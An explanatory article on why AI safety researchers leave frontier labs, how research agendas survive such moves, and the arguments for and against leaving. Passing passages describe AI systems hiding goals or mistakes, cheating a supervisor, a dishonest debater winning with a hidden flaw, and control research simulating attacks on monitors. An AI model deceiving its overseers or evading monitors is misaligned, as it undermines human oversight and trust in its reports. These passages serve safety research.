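# AI safety researchers who leave frontier labs to continue their work elsewhere

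## How safety research loses support inside an AI lab, and where its researchers go

AI safety research is the study of how to prevent AI systems from doing serious harm, either because people misuse them or because the systems pursue goals their makers didn't intend. Alignment is the part of this research that deals with getting a system to do what people intend. Much safety research happens inside frontier labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies sell the same kind of models that their safety researchers study, so the researchers compete with product teams for chips, colleagues and management's attention, and sometimes lose. Many have left since 2020. Some have tried to continue the same research at a rival lab, a new company, a nonprofit or a government institute, and whether the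 research survives the move depends largely on what it requires.

### What a safety agenda is and what it needs

A safety agenda is a continuing research programme on one safety question, with its own methods, people and resource needs. For example, OpenAI's "superalignment" team, announced in July 2023, gave itself four years to work out how to align AI systems much more capable than any human. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, discussed the plan in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). The team would build a trustworthy AI researcher of roughly human ability, then use it to solve the rest of the problem.

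Most of the research agendas that people have tried to continue after leaving a lab fall into a few types. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the main model learns to give answers that the second model scores highly. The method depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one.

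Scalable oversight research looks for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily judge. Anthropic gives the example of millions of lines of code too complicated for its own staff to follow. In one approach, called weak-to-strong generalization, researchers train a stronger model on a weaker model's labels, as a stand-in for people supervising systems smarter than they are.

Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Some researchers want to reverse-engineer the whole mechanism, while others use lighter tools on immediate problems such as detecting hidden goals, an approach that *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists as pragmatic interpretability.

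All of this work takes resources that a lab's management controls, including staff who know how to run experiments at scale and compute, the computing power (mostly specialised chips) that trains and runs AI models. Researchers inside a lab can also study models that the company has not yet released. They may have white-box access, which lets them examine a model's parameters and internal activity as well as its answers. Outsiders can get white-box access only to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, study and modify, unless a lab gives them permission to examine its other models. Management also controls internal data, including records of training runs, the ratings people gave to answers, and logs of what a model did in use.

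A safety team also needs a senior person who can argue for its agenda when the company divides up its resources. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) interviewed half a dozen people who knew the superalignment team's work, who said Sutskever was the only member with enough political capital to win compute for it. He voted with OpenAI's board to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and never came back to work after the staff revolted and Altman returned. The team continued with the same people and research question for another six months, but it no longer had anyone who could argue for it.

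### Three ways support ends

A lab deprioritizes an agenda when it gives the work less compute, staff, access or management attention than it needs, even if the lab never closes a team. The least visible way is to turn down requests. According to Kahn's sources, OpenAI reassessed compute budgets every quarter, and a team that had a new idea between budget meetings could request extra "flex" compute. The sources said the company's leaders routinely rejected the superalignment team's flex requests, and that the team's total budget never came near the 20% of compute OpenAI had publicly promised. The team published experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but its more ambitious ideas stalled.

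These sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, but the shortage is not in much doubt, because Leike had by then written publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". Its cause is less certain. Five of the sources told Kahn that the shortage grew worse after the fight over Altman's dismissal, which is consistent with the explanation that the team had lost an advocate. One objected that the team had been short of compute from the beginning, and if that is right, even a co-founder's backing had not been enough to prevent it.

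Safety research's loss of support makes the news when a lab dissolves a team. In May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike had both resigned, OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members of its superalignment team that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. It has since broken up other groups in much the same way. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that one of these groups had seven people. OpenAI disputes a report that it also disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026. The research can continue after a team is dissolved. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that some of those who stayed after superalignment closed had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects.

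A lab can also keep its safety researchers but move them to products or to the safety problems of the next release. When Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach that put much more weight on testing models then in development than on theoretical ways of making later, more powerful ones safe. Both are safety work, and a reasonable manager might well prefer the testing. But a researcher who moves from one to the other has changed agendas, even though the organization chart may not show it.

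Safety research can lose support inside a lab without anyone ordering it. Geoffrey Irving led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. He argues in *Reflections on AISI* that safety efforts inside AI companies cover a fairly narrow part of the available range. Some research is easiest to do inside a company, such as work that needs full-scale reinforcement learning or full white-box access to the most capable models, and people there can easily come to think that this is the research that matters. Irving also cites cultural preferences and "a dose of groupthink", and admits that he shared the view while at DeepMind.

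OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, takes the opposite view of such reorganizations. In a July 2026 memo quoted in TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, he wrote that integrating safety work with model development gives it an earlier and more direct role in decisions. That may be true of work on current models but not of work on future ones. About the only way for outsiders to tell is to look at what the reassigned people publish in the following year or two.

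### Why people say they left

Researchers leave for several reasons, and loss of support is often not the one they give. Leike's account is the clearest case of lost resources, but Leike also complained about priorities, writing that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Kokotajlo left because he distrusted management, so more compute probably would not have kept him. He had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership" and its ability to handle AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as capable as a person at every kind of task) responsibly. He told Goldman that his doubts began before the board crisis and that the removal of three safety-minded board members settled the matter.

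Others wanted independence. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI's executives on their readiness for AGI, left in October 2024. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that the company's limits on publishing had become too much, that nobody inside a company can be fully impartial about it, and that he had done most of what he set out to do there. He considered some limits reasonable, had helped write OpenAI's, and still advised most people who could work there to do so. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) is much more alarmed about the industry but has a related motive. Benton doubts that the public will ever support restraint while nobody outside the companies can see what they are building.

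Irving wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that he made the move because safety research was progressing slowly, too few technical people worked near policy, and he was uneasy that safety work in a lab tends to speed up AI as well. He left UK AISI in 2026 for family reasons, as he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area.

At least one person who left expressly denied any loss of support. John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He wrote that OpenAI's leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area", NBC DFW reported. Leike had written nearly the reverse three months earlier, but both could be sincere, since they had held very different positions in the company.

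Until Kahn and others reported on them in May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements let the company take back vested shares from departing employees who criticized it. Altman said the company had never done so and promised to change the terms. A polite farewell from before that date is therefore weak evidence that the person leaving had no complaint.

### Where they go

A rival lab is the closest match to the one a researcher has left, with large amounts of compute, frontier models and colleagues who can work with them. Leike and Schulman were both at Anthropic by August 2024 (Fortune, 2024), though Schulman left within about six months for a startup founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI has also hired from Anthropic. It brought in Dylan Scandinaro in February 2026 to run its Preparedness team, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed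 catastrophic model risks* (2026).

Founders of a new company can set its priorities themselves if they can raise the money for compute. Anthropic began this way when former OpenAI researchers founded it in 2021 (Kara, 2026, *Resignation of Mrinank Sharma from Anthropic and the Future of AI Safety*).

Researchers who move to a nonprofit lose most of the compute they had at a lab, but they are freer to choose their questions and to publish. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, announced Sequent, since renamed Resolution, a nonprofit that researchers from UK AISI's alignment team started with the alignment theory group Timaeus. Deccan Chronicle's *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (2026) describes another, whose founders want people to remain central to overseeing AI while companies increasingly use AI for that work.

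A government institute can influence policy directly, but it is also exposed to politics. Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, started as head of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on a Monday in April 2026. By Thursday the White House had pushed Burns out because of the Anthropic connection, according to a Washington Post report relayed in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The Commerce Department, which runs the centre, said only that it had decided to go in a different direction (The Daily Signal, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026).

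| Date | Who | Move | Destination | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | A group of OpenAI researchers | OpenAI to Anthropic | New company | Kara |
| April 2024 | Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind to UK AISI | Government institute | Irving |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike | OpenAI to Anthropic | Rival lab | Fortune |
| Mid-2024 | Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI to Safe Superintelligence | New company | Fortune |
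| August 2024 | John Schulman | OpenAI to Anthropic | Rival lab | Fortune |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage | OpenAI to nonprofit policy research | Nonprofit | Brundage |
| February 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro | Anthropic to OpenAI | Rival lab | TNW |
| April 2026 | Collin Burns | Anthropic to CAISI, for four days | Government institute | Slashdot |
| June 2026 | UK AISI alignment researchers | UK AISI to Resolution | Nonprofit | Clark |
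| August 2026 (reported) | Rishub Jain and others | Google to a new nonprofit | Nonprofit | Deccan Chronicle |
| September 2026 (announced) | Joe Benton | Anthropic to METR, which assesses AI risks | Nonprofit | Benton |

### Telling whether an agenda has survived

Many departures are not attempts to continue work elsewhere, and it would be unfair to count them as failed attempts. Mrinank Sharma, who headed a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 planning to study poetry, and the OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig quit the same week over advertising in ChatGPT. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* covers both. Jacob Coxon, the subject of The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026), moved from OpenAI to Anthropic hoping for more caution, then left the industry. He had worked on training models and had no safety agenda to continue. Brundage deliberately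 left some projects for a colleague's team to take over. When Irving first left DeepMind, he thought he was setting technical safety research aside.

Safety researchers seldom leave as a team, even when they mean to continue their work. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, estimated that about 16 of the roughly 30 people working on AGI safety there remained by August 2024, and described the rest as "individually giving up". This is only one person's estimate, but Goldman's article supports it by naming people who left separately over several months.

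For those who do try to take an agenda with them, four signs show whether it has survived:

1. The research question is the same. A shared label such as "safety" or "alignment" is too broad to settle this. If a group used to ask how people can supervise systems smarter than themselves and now tests current chatbots for dangerous knowledge, it is doing useful work on a different agenda.

2. A core of the same people is working on it. Much of what a research group knows, such as which experiments failed and why, never reaches a paper. When strangers take up the question elsewhere, the field still has the agenda, but the departure did not save it.

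3. The group has enough compute and access for its experiments. What counts as enough varies enormously. A theorist may need very little, whereas a study of how a frontier model changes during training needs the model, its internal activity and the chips to train it again.

4. The group produces results that others can check. That means papers with enough detail to repeat the work, and better still code, data or a demonstration on an open-weight model.

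A well-funded company may keep the research question, the people and the compute but publish nothing, so outsiders can't tell whether its agenda is still active. A nonprofit may publish steadily on the original question but use much weaker models than its founders once did, which raises the question of whether its results hold for stronger ones.

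## The case for leaving

The strongest defenders of leaving see it as more than a last resort for rescuing work that management no longer wants, because they think some safety research goes better outside the labs even when nobody has cut its budget. Geoffrey Irving, who used to believe the opposite, makes this argument at length.

### How a lab's safety research narrows

When Irving left Google DeepMind in December 2023, he thought most of the safety research he would want to do belonged inside an AI developer, where researchers had deeper access to frontier models and could work at a larger scale. By May 2026, after two years at UK AISI, he had changed his mind. In *Reflections on AISI*, he called his earlier view "a bad take" and wrote that independent researchers could do far more than he had assumed with his "AI lab blinders on". He attributes the narrow range of safety work inside labs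 to comparative advantage, cultural preferences and groupthink.

Comparative advantage is the economic argument for specializing in what you do best relative to others. A lab has frontier models and enormous amounts of compute, so it gets the most from experiments that use them. Irving accepts this but disagrees with treating those experiments as the most important work. A proof about whether an AI system could cheat its supervisor takes little compute, so a lab has no particular advantage in producing one.

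The labs' culture favours experiments over theory. Irving told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and runs a podcast, that the labs have learned from decades of machine learning that experiments work. He said they were once a bit dismissive of theory and now say they want to do it, but still do hardly any. This worries him because nobody can yet experiment on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, and good behaviour in today's models may not carry over. In about 2022, DeepMind's Sparrow project had a model that answered factual questions without saying racist things. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. The interviewer objected that stronger models generalize better. Irving said that might be true, but he thought the labs were relying on it too heavily.

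Irving says less about groupthink, but he suggests how it might arise. In 2018 or 2019, when both worked at OpenAI, he and Dario Amodei disagreed about whether a model trained on good behaviour would stay good as it grew more capable. Amodei expected that it would, and Irving doubted it. Irving now suspects an "evaporative cooling effect", in which the doubters drift away and the people who remain are more optimistic on average, though nobody has changed their mind. If he is right, each doubter who leaves also slightly narrows the range of views at the lab, which is a drawback of following his advice.

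Irving also thinks individual researchers overrate how much their lab needs them. Labs already employ many safety researchers, so one more person adds less there than at a nonprofit or in government, and the lab would probably "pick up the slack" to some degree if one left. He adds that it would probably be bad if they all left at once. This is a good argument for someone working on a popular problem. It doesn't apply to someone whose agenda the lab has deprioritized, because the lab is unlikely to replace them, although they also give up less by leaving.

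Irving led safety teams at two labs, so he knows the culture he is describing. But he has not worked at a lab since 2023, he gives no figures on what labs work on, and he published his change of mind when he was about to start his own nonprofit.

### Why Resolution stayed independent

That nonprofit, Resolution, could have joined a lab instead. Its founders concede that this would have solved several of their problems, including getting access to models, maintaining security and seeing how companies train their systems. They give two reasons for staying out.

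One reason they give for leaving is that they "might need to yell". They hope to find alignment methods that work, but if they find only obstacles, they think it will be easier to say so loudly from outside. Irving later told 80,000 Hours that he had put this badly, because it sounded like something they would do at the end. He wants to publish and celebrate both obstacles and partial successes throughout. He points out that theorists already do this. Some of the most famous results on P versus NP, a central question in computer science, show that whole families of proof methods can't settle it.

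One obstacle Irving cites concerns debate, a scalable oversight method in which two AI systems argue opposing answers before a weaker judge. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes tested debate with people, who argued over physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. A dishonest debater could win with a long, plausible argument containing a flaw that neither side could locate. The honest debater could say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. Irving says there is still no good solution, and that other scalable oversight methods could run into the same problem. But Barnes found the problem inside a frontier lab, so labs can discover bad news about alignment. The case for independence depends on whether labs will keep looking for such problems and disclose them when they count against the labs' own plans. Miles Brundage's complaint about OpenAI's limits on publishing gives some reason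 to doubt that they will.

The founders' other reason is what they call the pull to uniformity. They believe safety research at the labs has "collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely experimental. A lab may promise a newcomer the freedom to try something else, but they think it is hard to avoid being drawn into urgent work on the systems that exist before superintelligence. This could happen without anyone breaking a promise. If a model is due out next month and has a known flaw, the lab needs everyone who can help fix it, while a question about superintelligence can always wait another month. Resolution's founders expect to feel the same pull, and say they will try to build a range of approaches into the organization from the start.

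Their own launch announcement also gives a good reason for caution. It says that no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet managed to affect how companies build frontier models. Independent researchers may keep an unfashionable idea alive for years and still have no effect on the systems it concerns.

### When trust is gone

Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research before he co-founded Anthropic, and his argument for leaving is about whole organizations more than single research agendas. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from November 2024, he calls it "incredibly unproductive to try and argue with someone else's vision". He says people with their own vision should take some people they trust and carry it out as a "clean experiment". He thinks that if it goes well, rivals will copy it, and that this changes their behaviour far more than arguing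 with a boss does. His main example is Anthropic's policy of adding safeguards as models reach more dangerous levels of ability. He says OpenAI and Google adopted similar policies a couple of months later.

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, doesn't think disagreement alone is a reason to leave. In Bloomberg Originals' *The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman* (2026), he says that he and his colleagues disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about safety, but that this was "not sufficient to leave", and that people at Anthropic disagree with him too. He says it was hard to stay because the leaders seemed dishonest and didn't seem to hold the values they professed. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer, his OpenAI departure* adds that although Amodei led the work on GPT-3, he came to see that his superiors made the key decisions on governance, safety studies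 and releases. Amodei now runs a competitor of OpenAI, which is a reason to discount his account.

His distinction is still useful. A safety agenda takes years and gets its compute in stages, so it depends on management's promises. A researcher who disagrees with management but trusts it can accept a compromise, such as half the compute now and more next year. A researcher who doesn't trust management has little reason to count on the compute promised for next year. OpenAI's superalignment team reportedly never got the compute that the company had publicly promised it.

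The hope that rivals will copy good practice is a weaker argument for leaving. In the same podcast, Amodei says he doesn't think AI companies can be trusted to keep to voluntary plans, which is partly why he wants regulation. Rivals also have much less to gain from copying research on a problem that may not arise for years than from adopting a published policy, which is easy to copy and easy for recruits and customers to notice.

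### A model of when people leave

Economists have studied similar departures in other industries. Older theories assumed that employees with a good idea would hide it for fear that the firm would take it. *A General Theory of Employee Entrepreneurship* (Ganco, Kaul and Raffiee, 2018) cites growing evidence that employees often tell their employers about the idea, and leave to start a firm when the employer isn't interested.

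The economists Klepper and Thompson (2010), in *Disagreements and intra-industry spinoffs*, built a model of this. A spin-off, in their sense, is a firm that employees of an existing firm found in the same industry. The parent firm must choose a strategy, which the model treats as a number, *x*. There is a best strategy, *θ*, but nobody knows what it is. The firm's value is

*A* − (*θ* − *x*)²

where *A* is what the firm would be worth if it chose perfectly. Small errors are cheap and large ones very expensive, since missing by 2 costs 4 and missing by 4 costs 16. Each manager gathers evidence and forms an estimate of *θ*. The firm then follows a weighted average of these estimates, in which each manager's weight is that person's influence. A manager who disagrees with the result thinks that the firm is losing value, by an amount equal to the square of the disagreement. When this loss reaches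 *k*, the cost of setting up a new firm, the manager leaves and founds one.

For example, with invented numbers, let 0 mean that all of an AI lab's safety effort goes into the next release and 10 that all of it goes into long-term research. One researcher thinks 8 is right and everyone else thinks 3. If the researcher has a fifth of the influence, the lab chooses 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 3 = 4. The researcher thinks this is 4 points too low, a loss of 4² = 16.

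| Invented case | Researcher's influence | Lab's choice | Loss the researcher sees | Cost of leaving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong backing from management | 0.5 | 5.5 | 6.25 | 20 | Stays |
| Some influence | 0.2 | 4 | 16 | 20 | Stays |
| Influence lost | 0 | 3 | 25 | 20 | Leaves |
| Some influence, and an outside funder | 0.2 | 4 | 16 | 12 | Leaves |

The researchers in the table left either because their lab stopped listening to them or because someone outside made leaving easier. None of them changed their mind about the research.

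Colleagues who share all their evidence ought to end up agreeing, so the model needs a reason why they don't. Klepper and Thompson assume that one manager has better information than the others and knows it, while the others think everyone is equally well informed and so give that manager's judgement too little weight. The dissenter's judgement is therefore better by assumption. Klepper and Thompson themselves say that the superior performance of spin-offs is "virtually built into the model", so it can't be used as evidence that safety researchers who leave are right.

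Their case histories do resemble what happens when a lab deprioritizes a research agenda. The laser maker Spectra-Physics looked into shrinking one of its lasers and decided against it. A research manager who had worked on the project thought more highly of the idea, left, and helped found Uniphase, whose small lasers led to hand-held scanners. When the laser company Candela declined to commercialize a smaller, cheaper laser, its chief executive and two colleagues bought its research division and continued the work. These examples are encouraging, but most of the histories cover leading spin-offs, and people who left with an equally good idea and failed would not be among them.

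### What the model predicts for safety research

The model predicts that safety researchers will leave after they lose influence, even if the lab's stated policy stays the same. Klepper and Thompson use this to explain why firms produce more spin-offs around a takeover or a change of chief executive. OpenAI's superalignment team fits the pattern, since its leaders resigned about six months after the board fight. Amodei's argument from trust would predict the same thing, though, so the timing doesn't favor either explanation.

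It also predicts more departures when outside money becomes easier to get. Resolution had a large grant from a single funder, Coefficient Giving, within months of its launch, and its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says the founders expect much more money to reach AI safety. A rise in departures over the next few years would therefore be poor evidence that labs were treating safety research worse.

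The model fits safety researchers least well on the question of who benefits. In the model, founders leave because they expect the new firm to be worth more under their own strategy. Safety research may earn its founders nothing, since any benefit from a safer AI system goes to everybody. Somebody else has to fund it, usually a donor who shares the founders' view of the problem. The work's survival then depends on the donor's judgement, which can't be checked against sales.

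The model also assumes that founders can pursue their strategy as well outside the lab as inside. But safety researchers who leave may lose access to the AI models they were studying. If that loss makes the work worth 10 less in the last row of the table, leaving now means giving up 22 in all to gain 16, so the researcher stays. Theorists would lose much less, so one would expect them to found nonprofits and experimenters to look for another lab. Irving and Jan Leike roughly fit this pattern, but two cases are weak evidence for it.

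The model doesn't cover moves to a rival lab, such as Leike's. Moving requires far less than founding an organization, but the researcher must again accept someone else's strategy. Other research on spin-offs is not much help here. Babina and Howell, in *Entrepreneurial Spillovers from Corporate R&D*, found that when firms spend more on research, more of their employees leave to join start-ups, with no measurable change in how many move to established firms.

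Finally, everyone in the model has the same goal and reports their beliefs honestly, and the managers disagree only about how to reach that goal. Amodei and Daniel Kokotajlo both say they left because they had stopped trusting the people in charge, a reason the model excludes. It also omits the value of waiting to see whether the next round of evidence settles the disagreement, so people in the model leave sooner than would be sensible.

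### What has to be true

Leaving preserves research only if the people who leave keep working on the original question. Irving's argument doesn't require this. A new nonprofit can widen the range of safety research by starting something that no lab was doing, and that may be well worth the money, but it doesn't save an agenda that a lab dropped.

Researchers who leave also need to be able to get the resources for their work. Theory mostly requires people and money. Some experiments can be done outside the labs too, and Irving notes that several results he relies on came from small open-weight models. He grants that studies of how a model's character changes under large-scale training might be easier in a lab. For the newest models, Resolution expects that labs may refuse access to groups without strong security, and that in some cases a lab may not be free to grant it.

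## The case against leaving

A researcher can agree with Geoffrey Irving that labs pursue too narrow a range of safety work and still think leaving one is a mistake. There are three independent objections to leaving: the work loses equipment and information it needs, research teams seldom stay intact after a move, and people who worry about safety can do more good inside a lab.

### Models, training runs and information

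Irving only partly changed his mind about independent research. In *Reflections on AISI*, he still grants that work needing full-scale reinforcement learning or full white-box access goes most smoothly inside a company.

Suppose a new model has begun to hide its mistakes, and a researcher wants to know why. Anyone who can use the model can show that it hides them, but finding out what happens inside the model when it does so requires white-box access. To find the cause, the researcher has to change whatever part of the training seems responsible, train the model again and check whether the behavior is gone. Someone outside the lab could do all of this with a small open-weight model, but that model may never have hidden its mistakes.

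It also helps to know how the lab trained the model. Outsiders who don't know this may spend months on a problem the lab has already fixed, or design a remedy that doesn't fit its training methods. The founders of Resolution count this lack of knowledge among the difficulties they could have avoided by joining a lab.

Irving's time in government is an example. UK AISI began to study AI control, which means keeping an AI system from doing serious harm even if it is trying to, before any developer had such defences in place. Its researchers had to simulate them, with one team defending and another attacking. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed real monitors. These are probably better to study than simulated ones, but outsiders can study them only with the companies' permission.

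Resolution expects access to the most capable models to get harder, because some will stay out of public reach for long periods after a lab develops them. Labs may demand expensive security before sharing these models, which is one reason Resolution's founders wanted a large organization where many research projects could split the cost. Three or four people who leave a lab with one agenda would have to cover it themselves. The founders also expect most of their impact to come from using AI to automate research, which requires so much model use that they will probably depend on the companies they chose not to join.

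How much researchers give up by leaving also depends on the difference between what the lab would have given them and what they can get elsewhere. A lab may give its researchers much less than it owns, as the superalignment team's shortage of compute showed. But even a team with almost no compute can look inside the lab's newest models and ask the colleagues who trained them how they did it.

### Whether a team's skill moves with it

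Nobody seems to have measured what happens to AI safety researchers' work when they change employers. The best-known study of a similar question, *Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008), followed star stock analysts, who research companies and advise investors on their shares, as they moved between investment banks.

An earlier article, *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004), covers 1,052 star analysts at 78 US banks. It counts as a star any analyst who made the magazine *Institutional Investor*'s ranking between 1988 and 1996, and it measures performance by changes in rank. Every year the magazine ranks the top four analysts in each industry, based on professional investors' scores on six criteria, including earnings estimates, stock selection and written reports. Of the stars who changed banks, 46% did poorly in the following year.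 Performance fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered five years later.

The size of the loss depended on where the analysts went and whether they went alone. The table pairs the 2008 study's results with the nearest equivalents in AI safety.

| Analyst's move | Effect on performance | Nearest equivalent in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| To a bank with better resources | No significant decline | Nonprofit to frontier lab |
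| To a similar bank | Fell, but only for two years | One frontier lab to another |
| To a bank with worse resources | Among the largest declines | Frontier lab to nonprofit |
| Alone | Among the largest declines | One researcher resigns |
| With teammates | No significant decline | A group resigns together |

Interviews in the 2004 article suggest why. One analyst who had left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank spent three days trying to get information from a company, when an assistant at Merrill could have got it in under an hour. Performance fell most among analysts hired to start a new line of business or to strengthen an existing team. The article attributes this to the first group having little to build on and the second having to fight the team already in place. Analysts who filled a vacated post did not decline. By analogy, a safety researcher should do best taking over from someone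 who has left a rival lab, and could struggle when building a team from nothing or joining an established one as an extra member.

Safety researchers tend to leave one at a time, which was one of the worst ways for analysts to move. Moving as a group doesn't always work either. When the bank Drexel Burnham Lambert collapsed in 1990, the head of its equities business took 70 people with him to County NatWest, a smaller firm that was trying to grow. Most of the stars left within two years because they couldn't rebuild what they'd had at Drexel.

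Even the milder result, a two-year dip after moving to a similar bank, would be serious in AI, where the superalignment team gave itself only four years to solve its whole problem.

### How far the comparison carries

In some ways, changing jobs should be easier for analysts than for AI researchers. Most of the analysts lived around New York and kept the same industry and clients when they moved. *Can They Take it With Them?* (Groysberg and Nanda, 2004), an early version of the study, argues that if even analysts' skills depend on their firm, the same is probably true in many other professions. A safety researcher who leaves a lab may have to change models, software and colleagues at once.

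The 2004 article itself warns against generalizing too far from one profession, and there are other reasons to discount its result. A ranking by clients depends partly on how well the bank's sales staff promote an analyst, so some of the fall may reflect lower visibility rather than worse work. Analysts also chose when to move. Many probably got their best offers after an unusually good year and would have slipped somewhat anyway. Those who moved to weaker banks may have been declining already. The study compared analysts who moved with stars who stayed, which reduces this problem but can't entirely remove it.

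Studies of inventors are closer to the case of a research group. *Teams and Bankruptcy* (Baghai, Silva and Ye, 2024) used patent records from 1980 to 2015 to follow US inventors whose employers went bankrupt, which is more like a lab closing a team than an analyst accepting a better offer. The inventors' output was 3 to 4% lower on average in the ten years after the bankruptcy than in the ten years before, with the largest drop in the first three years. Inventors who had shared every patent with colleagues at the firm had a 6% larger fall in patents and a 10% larger fall in citations per patent than those with no co-authors there. Moving together with past collaborators reduced the loss.

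Bankrupt firms may differ from others in ways that affect their inventors, so a study of co-inventors' deaths gives cleaner evidence. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) found that eight years after an inventor's early death, the surviving partner's patents, weighted by citations, were 15% lower. Close-knit teams accounted for the effect, and much of the loss was value the partners had built up by working together. A safety team whose members have spent years learning which of one another's ideas to take seriously could suffer a similar loss if some of them leave.

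Other evidence suggests that inventors keep most of their ability when they change firms. *Are Inventors or Firms the Engines of Innovation?* (Bhaskarabhatla, Cabral and colleagues, 2021) estimated that inventors' own knowledge and skill were 5 to 10 times as important as their firms' capabilities in explaining why some inventors produce more than others. The study covered more than 700,000 inventors at 2,500 companies, according to NYU Stern's *Why Are Workers at Some Companies More Innovative Than Others?* But all the companies were publicly traded, and presumably most could equip an inventor adequately, so the result is little evidence of what happens to people who move somewhere without the equipment they need.

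Researchers can also limit the damage before they leave. Anand (2012), reviewing *Chasing Stars*, Groysberg's later book on the analysts, reports that women, who made up 18% of the sample, had no significant decline in performance after moving. Groysberg's explanation is that men's networks inside the banks often excluded women, so they built relationships with clients and other outsiders, which they could keep when they moved. A safety researcher who publishes regularly, works with people at other institutions and uses public software can take more along than one who has worked only in a company's private code.

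On balance, the evidence suggests some loss, particularly when people leave alone for somewhere with fewer resources. I would not apply the 20% figure to AI safety, and the studies of inventors suggest the average loss could be much smaller.

### Doing more from inside

The remaining objection is about influence over the company, so it would hold even if researchers could take everything with them. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, left the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) for Anthropic in November 2025, after nearly seven years. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) explains his decision, makes a detailed case for working inside a lab, and answers the usual criticisms of that choice.

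Carlsmith joined Anthropic partly because it wanted help with the document that sets out how its model, Claude, should think and behave, and he thought his background suited him to the job. He acknowledges a strong argument that this work matters less than it seems. Most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, and better instructions won't do much to prevent that. He replies that even an obedient system could do great harm by following badly chosen instructions, and that the document's contents may affect how easily a company can get its model to obey. He also wanted to see first-hand how a lab works, after years of writing about the subject from a distance, and to work with the people most likely to put alignment methods into practice.

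He also argues more generally that frontier companies are unusually well placed to do some useful things. They can do alignment research on the newest models and publish it, show the public when a model behaves dangerously, set testing standards that other companies follow, and support regulation with the credibility of people who build the technology. They could also eventually use large numbers of AI systems to do alignment research. All of this requires people inside the company who want to do it and know how.

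Carlsmith distrusts any plan that relies on Anthropic to help with safety work when doing so would seriously hurt it commercially. A safety agenda often loses support because it competes with products for chips and staff, so its researchers may need their employer's help in the kind of case where he advises against counting on it.

He thinks there is at least a 10% chance that the technology Anthropic and its rivals are building will destroy humanity's entire future. He believes that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone. He still thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, even counting its part in speeding up the race, though he is less sure of this than he would like. He also argues that this question does not settle whether he should work there, because someone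 can do good work inside a harmful institution, and he knows people who do.

Another criticism is that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who care about AI safety, which encourages groupthink, makes people reluctant to criticize the company and leaves other organizations short of talent. Carlsmith mostly accepts this. He thinks his particular job is more valuable at Anthropic than elsewhere, but says he is otherwise "biting the bullet".

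### Lending the company a good name

Critics also say that when people known for worrying about AI join a company, the public trusts it more than it should. Carlsmith responds by stating publicly how far his endorsement goes. He prefers Anthropic's attitude to safety over that of some competitors, and he accepts that joining conveys this. But he doesn't endorse everything it has done, suspects he would push harder than it does for regulation, and feels no duty to defend it. Before joining, he agreed with Anthropic that it would have to approve only what he writes about his work there. He can publish on anything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks for himself. He says that if this arrangement fails in practice, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave.

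This answer is unusually candid, but many people won't read it. They will learn only that a well-known writer on AI risk now works at Anthropic, and Carlsmith concedes that some misunderstanding may be inevitable. Few safety researchers publish anything comparable when they join a frontier lab.

In the LessWrong discussion of Carlsmith's essay, one commenter argued that someone who helps decide how a model should behave shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by honestly concluding that the model is unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real but planned to accept Anthropic shares anyway, at least for the time being, partly to give money away and partly for his own and his family's security. Another commenter pointed out that many Anthropic employees seem to share his fears, yet the company's lobbying doesn't appear to reflect them. If that is right, it is a more serious problem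 for his argument, which depends on employees having some effect on what the company does.

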